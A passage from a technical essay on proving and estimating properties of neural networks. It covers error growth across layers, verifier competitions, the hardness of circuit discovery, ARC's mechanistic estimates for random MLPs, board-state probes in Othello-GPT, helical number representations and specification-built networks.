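Multiplying the matrices out would have solved the problem, and Gross agrees with Filan that this is practical even in a large network. But the method fails when there are nonlinear steps between the matrices. A product of matrices is a single matrix, so one can compute it once and use it for every input. ReLU sets different entries to zero on different inputs, so a layer of 3,000 ReLU neurons can act as up to $2^{3000}$ different matrices.

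Worst-case error can grow exponentially with depth. If each layer can at most double an error, then 12 layers, as in GPT-2, can multiply it by 4,096, and 96 layers by about $8 \times 10^{28}$. Training could strictly limit how much each layer magnifies a change, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that such limits force attention to spread out, while many algorithms need it to focus sharply on one token. The Max-of-4 networks, for example, depend on sharp attention. Gross and colleagues suspect that real networks often have no short explanation for why errors don't build up from layer to layer.

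### Interference between overlapping features

Superposition produces many small error terms of this kind. GPT-2's activations have 768 entries, and two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.036. Suppose 101 features with such directions are active, each with strength 1. Reading one feature with a dot product gives its own value of 1 plus interference from the other 100. With random signs, the interference comes to about 0.36, and the feature is still readable. In the worst case it comes to 3.6, and one can't tell whether the feature is present.

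A proof that uses these figures must first establish that the directions are nearly perpendicular. Gross says that the straightforward way is to compute the dot product of every pair, and that doing it much faster for random directions would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. I think computing every pair is manageable for a single layer. An SAE with 131,000 latents has about 8.6 billion pairs, which a modern graphics processor can work through in seconds. But this only limits each interference term separately, and the proof still has to deal with every combination of 100 features that some input could activate. One also cannot simply delete the interference, because other parts of the network use the features that cause it.

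Pairs also make the crosscoder recipe computationally demanding. Gross estimates that a proof of this kind needs roughly as many model runs as the square of the number of latents, because any two latents might interact in some neuron. With 131,000 latents, that is about 17 billion runs, so the proof is shorter than brute force only for a dataset with more inputs than that. Following each latent separately would take much less computation, but if 100 latents were active at once, the proof would have to treat 99 of them as errors at full strength.

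### What current verifiers can handle

Verification software loses information in a similar way. The simplest verifiers start with a range of values for each input and calculate a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and one neuron outputs $x$ and another $-x$. Their sum is always 0, but a program that stores only the two ranges can only place it between −1 and 1. Better programs store linear formulas, so that $x$ and $-x$ cancel. If the resulting ranges are still too wide, these programs pick a neuron that could be on or off, split the problem into a case for each, and repeat the calculation. Splitting on twenty such neurons can produce about a million cases.

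*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* compares 13 such programs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. A few of the benchmarks show what makes a problem hard:

| Networks | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Problems the winner solved |
|---|---|---|---|
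| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Generated views from a car | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Indoor objects, with a tiny camera movement | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters matters less than one might expect, because difficulty also depends on how much the input can vary. A network with 68 million parameters is manageable if only five numbers can vary, and so is one with thousands of inputs if each can change only slightly. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2's 124 million, but in some of its 18 problems only one pixel of the image may change.

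Transformers are much harder to verify. The two in the competition's image benchmark have about 70,000 parameters each. Their designers cut them down to two or three layers and replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. They classify only about 60% of small photographs correctly. The verification problems allow each pixel to change by a single brightness level.

Nobody can yet carry a region of inputs through a whole language model with these tools, so Ladner and Althoff worked on one layer of GPT-2 at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proved bounds on attention in GPT-2's first two layers, for small regions around five samples. The first layer takes about a second per sample. The method also works on the second layer of GPT-2 medium, a somewhat larger version. The largest open models today have thousands of times as many parameters as GPT-2.

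### Finding a circuit and checking it

Faster computers and better programs will extend these limits, but part of the difficulty is in the problems themselves. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) considers networks made only of MLP layers. It proves that deciding whether such a network contains a circuit, within a given maximum size, that gives the same output on its own for one given input is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is quick to check, but nobody knows a method of finding one that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think there is none. Shallow networks are no easier in general, and even finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size is hard.

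These results concern how hard it is to find a circuit, and the search doesn't add to the length of a proof. A circuit that took a year to find could be checked by running it once. But if the circuit has to agree with the network on *every* input, checking it involves all the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this puts the problem in a class that most experts believe is harder still.

Some networks very probably have true properties with no short proof, whatever method one uses. Another benchmark in the competition illustrates why. Its networks encode logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables, and a network can produce a certain output exactly when some assignment of the variables makes its formula true. A proof that the network never produces this output is therefore also a proof that the formula can't be satisfied. If every true claim of this kind, for formulas of any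 size, had a short proof, then the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which few complexity theorists believe.

That argument concerns the worst networks one could construct. The Max-of-4 networks have short proofs, and training may well favour networks that are easier to reason about than random formulas. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

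They also identify some easier problems. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the output on a given input, together with one neuron it can't do without. This can be done by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last one removed. Another is to find all the neurons that are active on every picture in one list and inactive on every picture in a second list, which only requires running the network on those pictures. The result is a provable claim about a feature, but it covers only the pictures in the two lists.

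### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Rounding, which many verifiers ignore, makes the order of operations matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs.

The organisers of the verification competition had to change their rules because of this. They used to accept counterexamples that broke a problem's conditions by a small amount, so one program could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers calculated its output with fixed versions of the software. If that output violated the property only when they allowed an error of 0.0001, the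 program still got its points, but the result didn't count against anyone who had proved the property. The organisers acknowledge that in such borderline cases no answer is independent of the software.

Rounding adds another structureless error, though a small one. A single 32-bit rounding changes a number by at most about one part in 17 million. Over a sum of 10,000 terms, the worst-case error is about 0.06% of the terms' combined size, and the typical error is roughly a hundred times smaller. Language models usually run at lower precision, so proofs about them must allow for larger errors. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, already accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Of all the obstacles to proofs about large models, rounding looks the most like an ordinary engineering problem.

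### Would better AI provers help?

In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, with versions that Lean can check. The theorem is about the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. It implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, so one might expect systems that can solve it to make progress on trained networks too.

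They probably will, wherever the difficulty is in finding a proof. AI is already good at building the tools. The program that came second in the verification competition, Vibecheck, is the work of two researchers at Stony Brook University who had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months. It solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. (The competition doesn't yet require a program to output a proof that others can check when it reports that a property holds. The organisers name this as a long-term goal.)

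But mathematicians had an exact statement of VP ≠ VNP for more than forty years before anyone proved it. The claim about the pedestrian latent still has no exact statement, and if an AI system proposed one, people would have to judge whether it was the right one.

No prover can find a proof shorter than the shortest one, and nobody knows how short that is for a given claim about a large model. Checking a proof that depends on every weight requires reading every weight, but for a trillion weights this takes only about as much work as computing one token of output. That is far less work than checking $10^{47}$ texts, and AI systems may find proofs between these extremes that people would have missed. They could also search for a very long time, since only the checking has to be short. Gross sees this as a reason to ask AI systems for proofs rather than labels. A system can produce a plausible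 label for a neuron without understanding it, but people can grade a proof by its length and the tightness of its bound.

### Making networks easier to prove things about

Gross tells Filan that nothing so far looks like a "fundamental total obstacle" to scaling proofs up, partly because the first big reduction in computation required so little understanding. Knowing that a Max-of-4 network finds its answer by attending to a single number was enough to get from checking every input to the cubic proof.

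Gross proposes changing the network to deal with the structureless error. Further training could suppress the remainder where it does nothing useful. Interference from useful features has to stay, but one could replace directions that happen to be nearly perpendicular with directions chosen by a rule. For example, mathematicians can write down 525,312 directions in 1,024 dimensions such that the dot product of any two is 0, 1/32 or −1/32. The rule guarantees this, so nobody has to check the pairs. But it doesn't determine how the overlaps add up, and 100 of them could still total 3.1 in the worst case.

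If researchers alter a network to make it easier to verify, the theorem would be about the altered network, which is fine as long as people use that version. Ladner and Althoff's retraining has already made an SAE easier to verify, but an SAE only has to reconstruct activations. A language model would have to keep all its abilities while its internals changed.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) draws on renormalisation, a method from physics. Physicists studying a magnet replace each small block of atoms with its average, work out how the blocks affect one another, and repeat the process with larger blocks. At each step, some details of the original description matter less, until physicists can ignore them, while others matter more.

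Greenspan and colleagues want to describe networks in the same way, with coarse features made up of finer ones. Larger SAEs already give a hint of such a hierarchy when a latent for scientists splits into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The part that bears on proof is a condition they call separation of scales, under which one can safely ignore the fine detail at a chosen level of description. Suppose one could prove that the influence of an omitted detail at least halves at every step. An error of $\varepsilon$ introduced at each step would then add up to at most

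$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots\right) = 2\varepsilon$$

however many steps there were, instead of growing 4,096-fold over 12 layers.

This research agenda doesn't yet contain a bound for any trained network. In a magnet, distance determines which details are fine and which are coarse. A language model has no obvious equivalent, though Greenspan and colleagues list several candidates, such as the length of text over which a feature stays relevant. They hope for guarantees "or at least diagnostics". I would also worry about the averaging, because the average effect of the fine detail can be tiny even if 10,000 terms line up on some input and add up to 100. A worst-case guarantee would have to show that the detail fades on that input too.

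## Can mechanistic estimates stand in for proof?

When an interpretation leaves out 10,000 small terms, a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up in the same direction. ARC would rather assume that they don't, unless someone has pointed out a reason they would. It considers proof too strict a standard for large networks because it is hard to prove that a structure is absent. Mathematicians have no proof that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, but they have good reason to expect it because they know of nothing that favours one digit over another. ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way and get a mechanistic estimate, a figure for a network's average behaviour that a program computes from the weights without running the network on any samples.

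### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the basic rule, which they credit to a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. If we can estimate the averages of $X$ and $Y$ and know nothing about how they are related, our default guess for the average of their product is

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

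and we revise the guess if we later notice a connection.

The main example is twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A number near $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about $1/(\ln N)^2$. Near 10,000 that is about 1 in 85, so we expect about 1.2 pairs between 10,000 and 10,100.

But the two events are related. If $x$ is an odd prime, then $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The correction for 3 lowers the estimate, because both numbers avoid being multiples of 3 for one $x$ in three, while independence would give $(2/3)^2$, or four in nine. With similar corrections for 5, 7 and so on, the estimate rises by about 30% overall, to 1.6 pairs. The true count is four, and the difference could easily be chance.

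The rule can also fail completely. Applied to $x$ and $x+1$, it predicts with probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even. The probability of 1 accounted for chance, but not for the possibility of overlooking a fact like this.

A proof checker accepts a proof, accepts a disproof, or gives no verdict. Christiano and colleagues want a "heuristic estimator" that takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess. They list six conditions it should meet, including that the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and that repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator that met all six, and their own best candidate sometimes returned probabilities below 0 or above 1. *Algorithmic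 Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that hardly anyone else has tried to formalise heuristic arguments, though mathematicians use them routinely.

Even an ideal estimator would sometimes become less accurate when given a valid argument. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each 1 or −1, and we know nothing else, so our guess for their sum is 0. A proof that $A = 1$ moves the guess to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the sum is −1, so the original guess was closer. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can therefore push the estimate in the wrong direction using only valid arguments.

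### Counting surprises

An estimate also needs a measure of how good its explanation is. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, how much had to "work out" for the explanation to hold and how surprising the fact remains once we accept the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves each use all eight inputs and meet in a final gate. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output counts as a coin toss that happened to come up "true", so the total surprise is 256 bits.

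| What we have noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits still surprising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Noticing an OR gate helps a lot because its output is true for three of its four possible inputs. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates has little net benefit until one also notices how the ANDs and ORs match. Together, these observations show that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other, so the OR of the two halves is always true.

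In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but the accounting works just as well for explanations that aren't proofs. It replaces the two measures used for compact proofs, length and tightness, with a single number, and it also gives a point at which to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and copying it in negated form, so there is no further structure to find. For a trained network, ARC's *AlgZoo* defines full understanding as an estimate whose total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

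### From the weights to the average output

In May 2026 ARC published its most developed example of a mechanistic estimate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies untrained MLPs with random weights and $n$ neurons in each layer. The task is to find the average of each output when the inputs are drawn from a standard Gaussian in $n$ dimensions. The usual method is to run many random inputs through the network and average the results.

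Their method keeps track of cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. The third and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The algorithm picks a highest order $K$ and then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and everything else is 0.
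2. At each weight matrix $W$, it updates the cumulants by an exact rule. The means $\mu$ become $W\mu$ and the covariances $\Sigma$ become $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. For order $k$, it multiplies the table of cumulants by $W$ once for each of its $k$ indices.
3. At each nonlinear step, it estimates the new cumulants from the old ones and drops everything above order $K$.
4. After the last matrix, it reads off the means.

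For a single neuron the nonlinear step needs no approximation. Let $Z$ be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. ReLU removes the negative half, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)] = \int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

To get within about 0.001 of this by sampling, one would need some 340,000 samples.

The next layer is harder because the output of a ReLU isn't Gaussian. Suppose a second-layer neuron subtracts one such output from another, independent one, and applies ReLU again. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.68. If we treat it as Gaussian, we estimate the neuron's average output as 0.329, but the true value is 0.282. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313. In a wide network, this error mostly disappears. If the neuron adds 128 independent outputs and subtracts 128 others, the sum is so close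 to Gaussian that the fourth-order correction is only about 0.04%.

Outputs in a real layer aren't independent, so the algorithm also needs their covariances. For two Gaussian inputs with standard deviation 1 and covariance $c$, the covariance after ReLU is

$$\frac{c}{4} + \frac{c^2}{4\pi} + \cdots$$

For two different neurons, $c$ is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.06 at width 256, so the later terms hardly matter. The algorithm handles repeated neurons separately because $c$ is 1 for a neuron and itself, which makes the later terms significant. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate handling and a related adjustment, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

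### Faster than sampling

They prove that, to reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, while their best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, which is faster by a factor of the width $n$. The advantage comes from storing the large tables of cumulants in factorised form. Without factorisation, the algorithm is only as fast as sampling.

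The theorem applies when the weights are independent Gaussians and the number of layers is fixed while the width grows without limit. The nonlinear steps must be polynomials, which ReLU is not, though Wu and colleagues believe the proof can be extended. The tolerance $\varepsilon^2$ must shrink at least as fast as $1/n^2$, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. The error is an average over random networks, so a few of them may have much larger errors.

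The experiments used ReLU networks and treated estimates from 17 billion samples per network as the true values. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm typically needed 10 to 100 times less arithmetic than sampling for the same accuracy, and sometimes over 100 times less. With two hidden layers, they needed around 1,000 times less. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code. ARC has since opened a contest to improve the estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest's first phase used networks with a depth of 32, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a post on its forum.

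For safety, the results on rare events matter more than the average speed. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a step that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became a small probability. The algorithm used about as much arithmetic as 5,700 samples. Sampling with that much arithmetic can't usefully estimate an event much rarer than one in 5,700, but the algorithm's relative error was still below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that.

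### Networks that have learned something

None of these networks had been trained, and training breaks the assumption that low-order cumulants are enough for an accurate estimate. Suppose three neurons each output 1 or −1 equally often, and a network has learned to make their product always 1. Each neuron has mean zero, and any two are independent, so their covariances are also zero. An estimate that stops at second order gives a probability of 1/8 that all three are 1, but the true probability is 1/4. Adding the third-order cumulant corrects this error, but a trained network could use combinations of ten or fifty neurons, and there are too many of those to track.

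ARC plans to give the algorithm "advice" about which combinations to track, and to update the advice at every step of training. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the much harder inductive step. One reason to follow the training is that the finished network might be impossible to analyze by itself. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing except what the program does, and a researcher at ARC concedes that weights scrambled like this would defeat any analysis of the finished network. The researcher also concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case with structure.

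The results for trained networks are modest so far. ARC trained tiny recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time, to find the position of the second-largest number. The smallest has 10 weights and reads two numbers. ARC used the weights to estimate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The total surprise was about 40 bits, plausibly the same number of bits that training had put in. ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 weights as well. It has not managed to understand one with 432 weights, which is right 95.3% of the time on lists of ten numbers. ARC identified what several of that network's neurons compute, such as the largest number so far, but could not use this to produce an accuracy estimate competitive with sampling. It would regard such an estimate as a major breakthrough.

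*Low probability estimation*, a talk on earlier work at ARC, covers small trained transformers with one to four layers. On these models, methods that used the weights beat plain sampling, but the best methods that only ran the model did better still.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) reports partial progress on an intermediate case, a network with a very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained.

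### Can anyone formalise heuristic arguments?

Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments, but nobody has created a formal language for them, as logicians did for proofs. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who worried about empirical regularities, thinks that creating one would be a revolutionary achievement. He also thinks that ARC's attempts have not got very far and that ARC has made the project a lower priority.

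ARC also assumes that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. The possible counterexample that Matolcsi finds most worrying is the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square tables of 1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles to one another. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. They are therefore committed to the view that it either is false or has a simple explanation everyone has missed.

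A colleague agreed that the goal is daunting, but replied that a framework that applied convincingly to neural networks would probably be useful even if the larger plan failed. In 2026, Paul Christiano replied that the plan had become more definite. ARC now wants estimators that get more accurate with more computing time and need no explanation for random networks. For a structured network, it hopes for a single explanation, about as large as the network, that would help answer typical questions about it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%.

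The change answers part of the objection, because ARC can test an algorithm against sampling without first settling what counts as a valid argument in all of mathematics. But Matolcsi had also said that one method explaining several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks would be impressive. The 2026 theorem doesn't meet that test because its networks are untrained.

### What an estimate leaves open

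Estimates can be much closer to the truth than proofs that give weak bounds. ARC's estimate for the Max-of-4 networks roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming the worst case. It came much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

An estimate that assumes independence can be far too low for rare disasters. ARC imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$, which is too small to measure by sampling. Without independence, we can prove only that it is at most $10^{-6}$. If a single cause produces all three conditions, the true value is $10^{-6}$, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

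For random networks, the theorem limits how often large errors can occur. If the mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2$, at most 1% of networks can have an error above $10\varepsilon$. A trained network isn't a random draw, so this limit doesn't apply to it. ARC also wants to train networks to minimise the estimated risk, which could favour networks whose risk the estimate misses as well as networks that are safe. The plan therefore depends on an estimator that stays accurate under this training, which ARC doesn't yet have.

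An estimate relaxes the need for a short derivation but gives no guarantee. It still needs a formally defined quantity and domain. The 2026 algorithm requires inputs with a known formula, and ARC has spent little time on real data or on what its tools should count as good behaviour. Given a formal distribution of texts, one could try to estimate how often a latent is active on a token other than "coff". But nobody could estimate how often it is active on texts that don't involve deception, because "involves deception" has no formal definition, and an estimate needs one as much as a theorem does.

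A mechanistic estimate could also succeed without referring to features. ARC expects its explanations to be as large as the networks they explain and perhaps just as incomprehensible to people. Researchers could then accurately estimate how often a model does something dangerous without knowing what any of its latents mean.

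## Which kinds of internal structure could admit a proof?

Much of the difficulty with a theorem about "pedestrian" or "deception" is that people dispute what the words mean. Some structures inside networks can be defined without such a dispute. For example, the rules of a board game determine what is on the board, and the entries of a matrix determine its rank.

### Board states

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc flips the lines of opposing discs that it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to continue lists of moves legally. Its training data didn't include the rules or the board, but a list of moves determines the board exactly, so "D5 holds one of my discs" is a formal condition on the input.

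Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the contents of each square from an activation. Linear probes were right about 75% of the time when the categories were "black", "white" and "empty", but accuracy reached 99.6% when they were "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player to move. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions, from "yours" towards "mine" on one square, made the network predict the legal moves for the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the push.

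Write $h(x)$ for the activation after the moves $x$, and $p_{s,c}$ for the probe's direction for square $s$ and content $c$. The claim is then

$$\forall x \in G,\ \forall s:\quad \arg\max_{c}\; p_{s,c}\cdot h(x) = \mathrm{Board}_s(x)$$

where $G$ is the set of legal games. Every symbol has a definition. The claim is also false, since the best probes get 0.4% of squares wrong, so a theorem would have to be a lower bound on accuracy. The domain for that bound is unusually good. Othello-GPT trained on random legal moves, and "choose each move at random from the legal ones" is a formula for a distribution.

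No short derivation is available. Even with only five legal moves per turn, there would be about $10^{41}$ games of 59 moves, too many to check one by one, and the network has eight layers and 25 million parameters. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) provide some material for a shorter proof in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, using the board as input. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule is that a neuron turns on when one square is empty, the next one along a diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine", which makes the empty square a legal move.

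A proof would have to treat the rest of the variance as error, and the rules don't capture the whole mechanism. For squares away from the centre, switching off the neurons for one such pattern cut the move's probability by more than 90% in only 34% of positions, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. Nanda and colleagues also found that late in the game the network often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the board right, so it may have another way of finding them.

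Probe accuracy can also mislead. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points out that one can predict part of the board from who played on each square and when, without working out any flips. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) cites evidence that the network's representation is fragile for boards that allow the same next moves. This makes sense because predicting the next move doesn't directly require telling such boards apart.

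A theorem that the network *uses* the board would have to establish causal abstraction, with the rules of Othello as the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $i$ is an edit to the network $\mathcal{L}$, $\omega(i)$ is the matching edit to the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$, and $\tau$ translates the network's states into boards and moves. Geiger and colleagues give a hand-made network with four true-or-false inputs for which the equation holds. Its neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ are equal exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so together they represent whether the first two inputs match. For Othello-GPT the equation holds only approximately, as the 0.10 errors show.

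A one-layer Othello-GPT is probably the most realistic target for a proof. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe recovers the board even from a model this small, and all the compact proofs so far concern networks of about that depth.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have equally exact content, and large language models represent them in a surprisingly regular way. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the activation for a number $a$ is close to

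$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big]^{\top}$$

where $C$ is a fixed matrix. The number has a position along a line and also on four circles. On the circle for $T = 10$, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so the position depends only on the last digit.

One can add two numbers by adding their angles. On a circle with period 10, 38 is at 288 degrees and 25 is at 180. The angles add up to 468, or 108 after a full turn, which is the position of 3, the last digit of 63. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add this way. In GPT-J, attention moves the helices for the two numbers to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation for a wrong number with the formula's value for the right one, the correct answer's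 score rose by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 when they used the true activation.

Here the domain is small enough to check every case. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and GPT-J gets 80.5% of them right with a particular prompt. For that prompt and a fixed version of the software, this figure is effectively a theorem. A bound on the distance between each activation and the helix is even easier to prove. Attention in these models doesn't use later tokens, so the activation for the first number doesn't depend on the second, and 100 short runs are enough, one for each possible first number.

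None of this covers sums that appear inside other text, such as a letter. It also leaves out the most interesting step, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation that they suspect the layers perform, which uses identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$. The helix may not be the whole representation either, since a general-purpose summary of the activations did better than the helix formula on three of five other numerical tasks.

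### Properties of the weights alone

Some theorems can be stated without referring to any concept. For example, if two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights, their activations are equal on every input, and one can prove this by comparing the two lists of weights.

A less obvious example is a token that can never be a model's top prediction. The last layer gives each token $t$ the score $w_t \cdot x + b_t$, where $x$ is the final activation. Suppose that $b_t$ is zero for every token and that $w_4$ is the average of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. The score of token 4 is then always the average of the scores of tokens 1, 2 and 3, so it can never be higher than all three, and no text can make token 4 the model's top prediction.

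Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for such tokens. This can happen because the final activation has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, typically about 1,000 against 30,000. For each token, they asked whether any $x$ satisfies

$$(w_i - w_t)\cdot x + (b_i - b_t) < 0 \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

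which is a linear programming problem with an exact answer. A faster search disposed of most tokens first, and the whole project took three days on a desktop processor. Thirteen translation models had tokens that they can never rank first (assuming that every entry of $x$ lies between −100 and 100). None of the seven language models did, including GPT-2.

These are theorems about trained models of practical size, and they cover every text, though they can only rule tokens out. If no $x$ puts a token first, then no text does, but an $x$ that does put it first may not be the activation of any text. The results also matter very little, because nearly all the affected tokens were stray characters, and Grivas and colleagues conclude that most practitioners need not worry.

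The any-algorithm theorem assumes that different texts always have different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves this under certain conditions, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all of them. An activation therefore contains everything about the text, including whether it mentions coffee, so the result can't single out coffee as something the model represents. The result also assumes exact real numbers. GPT-2's last activation has 768 entries, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each, while a text of 1,024 tokens can contain nearly 16,000 bits. Some long texts must therefore share the same rounded final activation.

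### Relations between parts

One can also prove that some parts of a network can't affect others. In GPT-style models, a later token can't change the activations at an earlier token. This follows from the architecture, so it holds for every text and every setting of the weights.

Other relations depend on the trained weights and on a region of inputs. Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 0 and 5 throughout a region, and each unit of activation adds 0.02 to the score of "yes" relative to "no". The neuron can then change the difference between the scores by at most 0.1. If "no" always scores at least 0.3 higher than "yes" in that region, the neuron can't change the answer. This assumes that the neuron acts directly on the scores; any effect through later layers would also need a bound. The statement doesn't require a label for the neuron, and its outcome is formal because it is a comparison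 of two scores.

The certified circuits for small image classifiers are relations of this kind. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* also has a theorem that sets a lower limit on the size of a circuit. A blocking set is a group of parts that a circuit cannot leave out entirely and still agree with the network, so every valid circuit contains at least one part from each blocking set. If the blocking sets include {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {4}, a valid circuit needs at least two parts, for instance 2 and 4. If adding parts never spoils a valid circuit, the smallest selection that contains a part from every blocking set is a smallest valid circuit.

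The researchers listed blocking sets of up to three parts. In some runs, the circuit they had already found was as small as the lower limit, which proves that no smaller one exists. Experiments can hardly support a negative claim like this. But the proof relies on a verifier, so for now it is available only for networks that verifiers can handle.

### Networks written from a specification

One can build a network with provable structure instead of looking for that structure in a trained one. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a plain-language description of each task, and the model wrote a short program that sets every weight of a network, without data or training. The researchers proved 12 of 15 networks exactly correct on a stated domain, one of them after correcting a single constant that had made every date fall on the wrong weekday.

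| Task | Inputs covered | What the proof checks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on 8-bit numbers | 327,680 | Every input | 4.5 seconds |
| Routing of network addresses | $2^{32}$ | $2^{20}$ patterns | 23 seconds |
| Checksum of a card number | $10^{16}$ | 145 states | 0.1 seconds |
| Finding genes in DNA | Strings of any length | 3 states | Under 1 second |
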